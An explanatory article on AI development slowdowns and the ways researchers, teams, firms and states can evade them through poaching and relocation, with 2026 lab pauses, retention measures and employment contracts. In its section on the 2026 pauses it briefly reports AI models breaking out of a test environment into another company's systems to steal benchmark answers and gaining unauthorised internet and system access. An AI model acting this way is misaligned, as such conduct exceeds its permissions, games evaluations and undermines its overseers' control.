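# Talent poaching and penalties for evading an AI development slowdown

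## Development slowdowns and the ways people can get around them

A slowdown in AI development is a deliberate reduction in how fast frontier labs advance their models. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single lab can slow down, as can several labs together, a state or a group of states. A pause is the strictest kind of slowdown, in which specified work stops entirely for a time.

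Researchers who know how to train a frontier model can get around a slowdown by resigning and continuing their work at an employer that has not slowed. Recruiting a competitor's staff, individually or as a team, is called poaching. Employers and governments already have some ways to punish or discourage such moves, but legislators and courts created most of them for other purposes, such as protecting trade secrets. Measures designed for an AI slowdown are mostly still proposals.

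### Four forms of slowdown

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) between pacing within a company (decisions that put safety before speed when the two conflict) and pacing across the field (processes that guard against a race to the bottom). A slowdown can take four forms. A single lab can pause on its own, or the whole field can slow down under a binding agreement among labs, a law that binds them all, or a treaty between governments.

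A lab can pause on its own without anyone's consent, but nobody can hold it to that decision. Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Even so, by late 2026 the unilateral pause was the only one of the four forms of slowdown that anyone had tried.

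The idea of a pacing agreement between labs predates 2026. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have labs halt together depending on the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. On 3 September 2026, the state legislators behind frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Nine days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own pacing proposal, and the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

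A slowdown was easier to endorse than to carry out. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

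A national law would bind every lab in a country, including unwilling ones. Amodei outlined one for the United States on 30 November. Labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and the government could block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot absorb the fixed costs. In early December the plan was still only an outline in an essay.

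An international slowdown had many supporters, but no government had adopted a text for one. In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it could be done safely (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). The same year, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist. By late 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the call.

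### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a security benchmark. In its research clusters, OpenAI first halted frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared them to resume one workload at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was on hold for longer, and had still not resumed on 18 August, the date of OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted on 28 August, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

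The September pause was shorter and apparently broader. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after what The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) described as a security overhaul. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the pause lasted 11 days and that OpenAI had also restarted internal use of its frontier models.

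Anthropic first paused only parts of its AI development. In April, it froze changes to its production RL environments, the practice tasks its models train on, for roughly a month because faulty ones were arriving faster than its systems could vet them. In the summer, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It also paused the higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By 31 August, most RL had resumed.

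Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next flagship model, the long and expensive first stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research runs continued. Dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities had already moved to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving.

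Neither company stopped development entirely. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post on the summer's events, gives a fair summary: each lab paused the parts of its pipeline that it could not trust and continued the rest. Few people would change employers over an 11-day halt, and Anthropic had other work for many of the engineers its delay affected. So the narrow pauses of 2026 are weak evidence either way on whether a slowdown drives researchers out. A year-long halt that shelved a whole group's research would be a much harder test of whether researchers stay.

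Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing means labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety bars, with no fixed delay. That is sensible as safety policy, but it means that a researcher inside a slowed lab may not know how long the pause will last.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

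Some of the demand for something wider than a unilateral pause came from the labs' own staff. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary.

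The letter opened with 1,134 names, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and had 1,224 a day later. Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reprinted a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He also noted the conspicuous absence of Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX.

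The signatories agreed on little beyond the request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves without waiting for the US government.

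They agreed that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that, according to experts, this is why the labs want a neutral, government-backed party to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Their statement does not mention researchers who change employers, though such moves are one way a slowed lab loses ground to its rivals.

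### Four routes of evasion

Every slowdown applies to certain people, firms or territories, and people evade it through those it doesn't cover. Four ways of doing this are relevant here, and each works better against some forms of slowdown than others.

| Route | One lab's pause | Pact between labs | National law | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher joins a lab that has not slowed | Defeats it | Defeats it if a capable lab stays outside | Works only across a border | Works only in a non-party state |
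| A team leaves together | Defeats it | Defeats it, since a new firm has signed nothing | Fails if the law covers new firms | Fails in any state that enforces the treaty |
| A firm moves work or headquarters abroad | Pointless, since the lab can simply resume | Fails if the promise follows the firm | Defeats it | Works only in a non-party state |
| A state recruits from abroad | Defeats it | Defeats it | Defeats it | Defeats it if the state is a non-party or cheats |

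The simplest case is a lone researcher who leaves for a lab that hasn't slowed down, which is why a pact needs nearly every lab to join. If three labs slow down and a fourth of similar ability does not, the fourth becomes the natural employer for anyone who wants to keep working at full speed.

Teams are harder to contain because they can start a lab that the slowdown doesn't bind. Thinking Machines launched with a high concentration of former OpenAI staff, including Schulman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, as FutureSearch noted in a forecast about such start-ups. A team can also join an existing large company. In 2024 Amazon hired David Luan and other leaders of Adept, a start-up building AI agents, and licensed its technology without buying the company, which avoided formal merger review, according to GeekWire. Neither case involved a slowdown, but both show that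 a lab's core staff can leave together and work elsewhere without anyone buying the lab.

Moving abroad helps a firm evade a slowdown only if the rule is tied to territory, so relocation mainly threatens national laws. The firm keeps its staff, code and working habits together, so it may lose less in the move than a team that starts again from nothing. It does need a host country with chips, electricity and a government willing to accept it.

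Recruitment by a foreign state is the most far-reaching way around a slowdown. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that a US–Chinese deal without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest actor caught up. Experienced recruits would presumably shorten both periods, though it is hard to guess by how much. A state that has joined an agreement can also cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of violator: covert state projects, established AI companies, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. Covert state projects are the hardest for inspectors to deal with because inspectors may not know they exist.

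### Why people matter alongside chips

AI progress comes from computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. Chips are the obvious thing to control because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. But a limit on chips leaves people free to keep improving data and algorithms. If researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same hardware, a fixed cap on hardware gives less protection every year. The draft treaty therefore pairs its chip controls with restrictions on research, and Scher argues that neither would be sufficient alone.

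One piece of evidence that Scher cites suggests that researchers can do quite a lot without a large cluster. His colleague Peter Barnett examined the algorithmic innovations used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that around half had taken less computing capacity than eight H100s, a standard AI chip. A cluster of that size is beyond most consumers but small enough to be effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and finding out which ones succeed takes a great deal of compute. This protects a slowdown against amateurs better than against defectors, because someone who has just left a frontier lab may already know which ideas worked in its large tests.

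Estimates of how many such people exist vary enormously with the definition. Scher and colleagues' figures range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. They consider tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. The LinkedIn headcounts behind the letter's tally total about 26,000 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including lawyers and salespeople. A far lower figure, "sub-150", is attributed to David Luan, but the attribution is unconfirmed. So small a number would make sense only as a count of people who can lead frontier work, a much narrower group than those who can contribute to it.

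The problem depends on how many people matter to AI development. If the number is 150, a single resignation can shift the balance between labs, and a government could keep track of all 150 people. If it is tens of thousands, most individual moves make little difference, but the departure of a team still matters, and any system of penalties has to work on the scale of a licensed profession.

Both pictures assume that humans still do the research. Scher expects AI systems to take over a growing share of it within several years. Until they become good enough, he argues, most AI research needs both human experts and compute. After that it needs only compute, so a rival trying to catch up would have much less reason to hire anyone.

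## Why researchers leave a slowed lab, and what the new employer gains

For now, frontier labs need human researchers, and a lab that slows down gives some of them reasons to leave. A faster rival can offer roughly what a researcher loses in a long pause: shares that are rising in value, an exciting project, standing among colleagues, and time on a very large cluster.

### What a pause costs a researcher

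Much of a frontier researcher's pay comes as shares, whose value depends on the lab's future profits. Those profits depend heavily on models the lab hasn't built yet, so if it stops building them, its researchers effectively take a pay cut. A LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, proposes warning every recruit on arrival that the company plans to pause one day and that the value of their equity "might tank" when it does.

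In 2026 the shares mattered more than usual because Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for IPOs. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* listed this among their advantages over rivals whose shares already trade. A researcher who expects an IPO within months will probably sit through a short pause, particularly if resigning means forfeiting unvested shares, but a pause long enough to spoil the IPO removes that reason to stay.

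A slowdown also takes away some researchers' projects. Most employees of a paused lab can carry on much as before, since the lab still has to run servers and clean data whatever it trains. But those training frontier models lose their work, and they tend to have the highest status in the company and some of the longest track records there. Moving to a safety team may be good for the world, but it can also make a leading expert a beginner in a new subject.

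Researchers may also feel that they are running out of time. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some think their expertise will command a premium for only a short time, because they expect AI systems to take over more of the work. Someone who thinks there are only three or four good years left would lose a large share of them by spending one at a slowed lab.

Researchers also leave because of what a rival offers them. Money is part of the offer, but researchers told Axios that they also care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. An executive recruiter attributed the motive partly to money and partly to "some ego about changing the world". A slowed lab can match a salary if it is rich enough, but it would have to end the slowdown to match an offer to lead next year's largest training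 run.

Researchers differ in how much they mind a slowdown. Some want their employer to slow down and would think better of it for doing so. According to a source who spoke to Axios, Amodei has worried about new people joining Anthropic for the money and not the mission. Those recruits would presumably be the first to leave in a long pause, so a lab that hires heavily just before going public may make a later slowdown harder.

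A pause would also make it more attractive to work outside the big labs. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, a contributor to the group Anima Labs who writes as antra argues that few outsiders try to improve model architectures because they expect the frontier labs to get there first. If those labs stopped, the work would become worthwhile for outsiders. Antra also predicts that somebody would break a ban on training new AI systems within three or four years, because the reward would be so large. That prediction comes from a casual online chat and isn't based on data. The argument about outsiders is ordinary economics, though, and it suggests that a researcher who leaves a paused lab to found a company would face less competition than founders do now.

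### Fear of departures as a reason not to pause

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post written after OpenAI's staff revolt of November 2023, argues that researchers' incentives affect the lab's own. A pause upsets capabilities researchers most, and they have the connections to rally the rest of the staff and knowledge that would speed up a competitor. Managers can foresee this, so they have a strong reason never to pause. Any lab that pauses anyway will keep losing people to labs that don't.

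The post adds that these departures harm everyone else. A lab pauses because its models have reached a dangerous region, and every researcher who leaves helps another company reach the same region. That company may not notice the danger, or may notice and keep going. So it is better for the world if a paused lab's researchers stay, even if they do nothing.

The post opens with the disclaimer that its author knows "approximately nothing about internal governance at AGI labs", and its list of remedies seems incomplete. The comments add much of what is missing, including most of the retention measures that a lab could adopt on its own.

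A lab could run an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause and warn staff if one looks likely within a year. The warning would spare staff a shock, but it would also give them a year to find another job while their shares were still worth something, and recruiters would know whom to approach.

**Planned "pause roles".** The post asks for a restructuring plan that the lab keeps up to date, so that fewer people have nothing to do. A commenter suggested also giving every employee a second assignment, a "pause role", to take up when the halt begins. The same commenter acknowledged that these roles are difficult to plan because the right work depends on what went wrong. A security breach and a model that deceives its developers call for different projects.

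Commenters disagreed about whether a lab could move people that fast. One could think of few large companies that had switched much of their workforce to new tasks within days or weeks, except when Covid forced them to. Another replied that software companies reorganise all the time, and that only a fairly small number of researchers would need new work. A third thought it feasible only for labs that already put a large part of their effort into safety. In 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of capabilities engineers to safety and security, which slightly favours the optimists. But Anthropic chose the timing of its delay, which a lab in an emergency can't do.

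Staff could also move to other projects. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* suggests letting them build narrow systems, such as better protein-folding or self-driving models, and better products from existing technology. Unlike the other remedies, this brings in revenue.

The post suggests paid time off for unhappy employees for as long as the pause lasts, even if that is several years. One commenter objected that a lab that pauses is already giving up its lead, and that spending its billions on idle researchers would be self-defeating. The commenter guessed that no more than a few thousand people have ever had the chance to experiment on large clusters. Paying them to stay home would take them off the market, but only until tens of thousands of newcomers learned to do the same work. Leave also does little for a researcher who wants to work, and if it leaves them free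 to accept another job, it may just fund their job search.

Paying staff in cash instead of shares, a remedy suggested in the comments, addresses the incentive to leave most directly. If a lab pays mainly in cash, a pause doesn't cut anyone's wealth. Another commenter suggested that labs buy back the shares employees already hold. The drawback is that unvested shares give people a reason to stay in ordinary times, whereas researchers keep the salary they have already earned wherever they go. A lab that switched to cash would find it easier to keep staff during a pause but harder the rest of the time. Few companies will make that trade unless they seriously expect to pause.

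One commenter pointed out that Anthropic's safety policy at the time already committed the company to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training. That commitment did not specify what the researchers would do during a pause.

Short pauses are possible without laws from several major governments, as 2026 showed. The most sceptical commenter thought any pause was probably impossible without such laws, whatever the labs did for their staff. That view is harder to dismiss for long pauses, because nearly every remedy on the list costs more the longer the pause lasts, and the lab has less income to pay for it.

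### How readily researchers move

The forum post relies on the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, put the figure at more than 700 that evening and reported that Marc Benioff of Salesforce was also trying to hire OpenAI's staff. The threat was credible because the signatories had jobs to go to. Data Center Dynamics' *Majority of OpenAI employees say they'll quit and join Microsoft* quotes their statement that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". Altman returned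 within days, and the mass move never took place.

The episode is good evidence that almost an entire lab can agree within a single weekend to leave if a company with plenty of compute promises to take everyone. It is much weaker evidence that staff would leave over a pause. The signatories wanted their old management back, and threatening to resign is easier than resigning. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, refusing probably drew more attention than signing.

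Meta's recruiting in 2025 involved far fewer people, but they actually moved. The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* names four researchers who had worked on OpenAI's main models, including Shengjia Zhao, who later signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had helped set up OpenAI's Zurich office after leaving Google DeepMind, also moved to Meta.

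People still argue about how much Meta paid. Altman and others at OpenAI spoke of offers worth more than $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told his own staff that only a small group of senior hires had received extremely high offers, and that these were "complex compensation deals", not cash bonuses. Both accounts could be true, because a package of shares spread over several years, perhaps with conditions, could exceed $100 million on paper while paying far less in the first year. Neither company was neutral, and the figure is certainly not a guide to what an ordinary frontier researcher could expect.

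OpenAI's response shows how a lab behaves when it fears losing staff. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, wrote that he felt as if someone had broken into the company's home and stolen something. He said that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp" and that he and Altman were working around the clock to talk to people with offers. But he would not keep anyone if doing so was unfair to the others. This limits any lab that tries to outbid a poacher, because raises for a few people soon cause resentment among the many who don't get them.

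At the same time, OpenAI stopped most of its operations for a week to rest employees who had been working up to 80 hours a week. A manager said the company had planned the break in advance. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Shuts Down for a Week* (2025) speculated that a collective break might protect tired employees from recruiters who would approach them individually. But an OpenAI executive warned colleagues that Meta would use the week to press them into quick decisions in isolation. The holiday had no connection to a safety pause, but the warning suggests that managers at a rich and fashionable lab saw a week off as a chance for a competitor to recruit their staff.

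Researchers kept moving between labs in 2026. In June Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models), left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. In July Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was reported to be returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Several of Meta's expensive recruits had also left, some of them for OpenAI.

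Companies also recruit whole groups through licence-and-hire deals like Amazon's with Adept. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team from Character.AI, the start-up he had founded, according to Axios. He later moved to OpenAI, which shows how little such a deal does to keep people after the contract ends. For a slowdown, the speed of these deals matters more than their price, because a buyer can get a working team in one transaction, including people who already know how to divide the work.

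Some researchers leave for companies in other countries. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì* reports that Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in February 2025 to run Seed, the division that builds its foundation models. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent in December 2025, and by July 2026 he ran a merged department covering all of its foundation models. Both men got an organisation to run as well as a salary. Not every recruit stays, however. Pang Tianyu, whom Tencent hired from a Singapore lab in February 2026, reportedly left in under nine months.

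None of these people left to escape a slowdown, so their moves don't show how many researchers would. They do show that leading researchers change employers often, that moving to a direct competitor carries little stigma, and that the best-funded labs will pay enormous sums for a few of them. A slowdown would give researchers another reason to leave, when they already have strong incentives to move.

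### Departures during the 2026 pauses

Nobody appears to have left OpenAI or Anthropic because of the 2026 pauses, or at least no news report seems to name such a person. Shazeer and Jumper changed employers before OpenAI's first halt, and they joined the two companies that later paused.

The most prominent exits that autumn, by contrast, were firings of researchers who had publicly urged caution. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, citing a "significant breach of trust", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. All three had posted publicly in September, either urging labs to slow down or warning about risks, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the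 outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and said the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni denied what he took to be an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. OpenAI denied that the firings had to do with raising safety concerns.

The lack of reported departures is only mildly reassuring. Researchers seldom announce that they are leaving because their employer has become too careful, and a move first discussed in September may not become public until spring. The pauses were also too short and narrow to be much of a test. Zvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by Thanksgiving.

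### What a recruit brings

If some researchers do leave, the new employer gets their labour. According to Axios, the most coveted researchers also offer things not found in papers or code, including judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists. One or two important hires can bring more, and one important departure can lead to others. The Zurich trio had already moved together once before Meta hired them.

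Judgement is hard to measure, but two studies of where AI progress comes from help show what it might be worth. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) used the original papers to work out how much hardware each of 36 innovations had needed, and found that about half could have been developed with eight H100s. The transformer came out of experiments on a single machine with eight older chips. Other innovations needed far more hardware, such as ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training across many chips, which took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

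Barnett notes that the count covers only published experiments. It leaves out the failures that came before them, everything closed labs don't publish, and often the later, more expensive work of checking that an idea holds up at scale. The hardware used for a typical innovation has also been roughly doubling every year, and if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

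Most of what the count omits is knowledge held by people who work at frontier labs. A researcher who remembers that an idea looked promising for two months and then failed in a large run can save a new employer those two months and the compute. Few people publish failures, so this knowledge rarely appears in papers. It is also easy to take to a new job, because it may amount to little more than advice not to try an idea.

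The second study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), explains why experience at scale matters so much. It starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference, and the combined effect of all those they tested was less than tenfold.

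The rest of the gain seems to come from changes that help more as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two of these changes. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time. To reach a low level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. The researchers trained only tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for frontier scale are extrapolations.

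The other change was a correction to a rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. Researchers at OpenAI published the rule in 2020, and it favoured the bigger model. Two years later a team at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The old and new rules are about equally efficient at small scales but diverge as the runs get larger. A group with a small cluster could therefore experiment for years without noticing the mistake, which someone who had seen the large runs could correct in one sentence.

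The two studies are compatible, because an idea can take little compute to discover and still be worth little until somebody applies it with enormous compute. So the damage a defector does depends heavily on where they go. A lone researcher who joins a university or a small start-up can generate ideas there, but can't easily tell which ones will still work at scale or benefit much from those that do. The same person at a rival frontier lab can do both. This also partly answers antra's claim that capabilities research needs little compute, since that is often true of discovering an idea but not of benefiting from it.

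Such knowledge loses value over time. Pronskikh (2026), in *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream*, studied scientists who left the former Soviet Union for the United States, and argues that those who arrived in the early 1990s did well because they brought methods that Americans didn't have. Soviet science had developed in partial isolation, so its expertise was distinctive but finite. As the émigrés published what they knew, their advantage disappeared, and scientists of similar ability who came after about 2000 got more modest jobs.

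One of Pronskikh's cases resembles the kind of hire an AI lab would most want. The long-time author of a program that simulates particle cascades took a senior post at an American laboratory in the early 1990s and brought the program with him. The laboratory built a group around it and recruited most of its members from the former Soviet Union. Pronskikh's account of the group relies on his own observation at a single site, and his subject is careers, not the pace of research. The comparison is still useful because closed frontier labs are also partly isolated from each other, which makes their staff's private knowledge valuable. A paused lab adds little to that knowledge, so what its researchers know about frontier training would be worth most to a rival in the first months after they leave.

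### DeepSeek and its home-trained staff

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models came close to the American frontier in late 2024, looks like a counterexample to the idea that frontier know-how moves with people and that a company with few people from frontier labs should therefore struggle. Johnston and Zegart, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of more than 200 researchers behind its first five papers and found that only 24% had ties to the United States. Of those, 63% had spent just one year there.

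In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering 356 researchers credited on seven papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. A core team of 31 appears on all seven papers, and ten of its members are among those 145.

DeepSeek trained its models efficiently. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 reportedly took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some observers doubt the DeepSeek figure. When asked what held the company back, DeepSeek's chief executive named American bans on advanced chips. He said money had never been the problem and didn't mention a shortage of people.

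This is some evidence against the idea that a lab must poach to catch up, but it is limited for two reasons. The 80 researchers with an American affiliation were the most accomplished group in the Hoover Institution's pool, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. An affiliation in these data may also be just a year at a university, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people had worked at a frontier lab.

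DeepSeek could also read what others had published. It had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and the other 12 came from elsewhere. Published papers gave the company much of the knowledge that it might otherwise have had to get by poaching employees. If a slowdown still allowed labs to publish, rivals could keep learning from their papers, and penalties for changing jobs would not prevent it. If labs stopped publishing, hiring their employees would become one of the few remaining ways to get their knowledge, and rivals would have more reason to poach.

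Many potential recruits have ties to more than one country. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* finds that the United States and China are extending their lead in producing and attracting top researchers. Jagran's *AI टैलेंट की जंग* reports from the study that about 60% of the 10,280 researchers with papers at a leading 2025 conference took their first degree in China, as did more than a third of those working in the United States. A Chinese company hiring from a paused American lab would find many people there who speak Chinese and have former classmates in Beijing, though where people studied is a poor guide to where they would go if their employer slowed down.

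### Two labs, one pause

A small calculation shows how much migration could undo a pause. Suppose two equally able labs have 100 researchers each, and a lab's output grows with the square root of its staff because each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Each lab then produces 10 units of progress a year. The first lab stops, 20 of its researchers join the second, and the other 80 do no capabilities work. The second lab's output rises to about 11 units a year, so migration makes up for about one of the 10 units lost to the pause.

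The second lab now has 120 researchers and produces √120, or about 10.95 units, a speedup of about 9.5%. The two labs' total output has fallen by about 45%, from 20 units to 10.95.

Defenders of the pause will quote the 45% and critics the 9.5%, but which figure is the right one depends on what the slowdown is for. If the danger comes when any lab first reaches some level of capability, the speed of the fastest lab matters, and the pause has made things slightly worse because work that would have taken the second lab twelve months now takes about eleven. Total output is a poor guide here because competing labs duplicate much of each other's work, and halting a duplicate doesn't delay the leader much.

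The total matters more if labs learn a great deal from each other, through publications or by copying each other's products, because the second lab then loses discoveries it had partly relied on. It also matters if the risk grows with the number of labs working at the frontier, since each could have an accident. But most arguments for a slowdown are about gaining time before somebody builds a dangerous system, and a pause that seems to halve the effort can gain none, so the 9.5% is usually the more relevant figure.

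The square root is an assumption, and it doesn't account for chips. Twenty new researchers don't bring any with them, so each person at the second lab now has a sixth less compute for experiments. If compute already limits how much the lab can do, the newcomers add nothing. No one has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research, as Scher notes, and estimates differ.

The paused lab's chips may matter more than its people. Frontier labs rely on the same cloud providers, and a provider with an idle cluster will want another customer for it. To see the effect, suppose output grows with the square root of staff multiplied by the square root of compute, and the labs began with equal staff and equal compute.

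| What moves to the second lab | Its speed | The two labs' total |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the staff, when compute is the only limit | No change | Down 50% |
| A fifth of the staff, no chips | Up 9.5% | Down 45% |
| A fifth of the staff and a fifth of the chips | Up 20% | Down 40% |
| No staff, all the chips | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| A fifth of the staff and all the chips | Up 55% | Down 23% |

The exact numbers depend on the formula, but under this one a paused lab that kept every researcher but gave up its cluster would do far more harm than one that lost a fifth of its staff but left its chips switched off. A lab that wants its pause to have an effect should therefore try at least as hard to keep its chips, whether idle or in use for safety work, as to keep its staff.

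The calculation also counts only the recruits' labor, not the knowledge they bring. Their labor saves the second lab about a month each year. If they can also steer it away from experiments that have already failed elsewhere, they might save it another two or three months all at once. That gain would be largest if the paused lab had been ahead, which is likely if it paused because its models had become dangerous.

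## Employment contracts: non-compete clauses, paid notice and forfeited shares

Researchers sign employment contracts long before anyone announces a pause, and those contracts may be a paused lab's only way to delay their departure. Only the employer can enforce them, so if a lab lets a researcher leave, neither a regulator nor another slowed lab can use the contract to object.

### How the terms work

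A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time. It takes effect when the job ends, so the person may have no income while it lasts. If they join a competitor anyway, the employer can ask a court to order them to stop, and can sometimes sue the new employer too.

Many employees obey non-compete clauses that a judge would throw out, because they fear a lawsuit and the loser in an English court generally pays the other side's costs. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) cites a YouGov survey in which around half of respondents thought their employer would probably enforce such a clause.

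Garden leave is a notice period in which the employer pays the employee but gives them no work. The employee is still under contract, so they may not take another job. They lose time and contact with the work but keep their salary, which makes garden leave easier to defend in court than an unpaid non-compete.

A non-solicitation clause bars an employee who leaves from recruiting former colleagues. It is the only one of these terms that addresses teams leaving together, but it is weak because colleagues can apply to the new employer on their own, and it is hard to prove who first suggested the move. Competition law treats these clauses quite differently from no-poach agreements, in which two employers promise not to recruit each other's staff.

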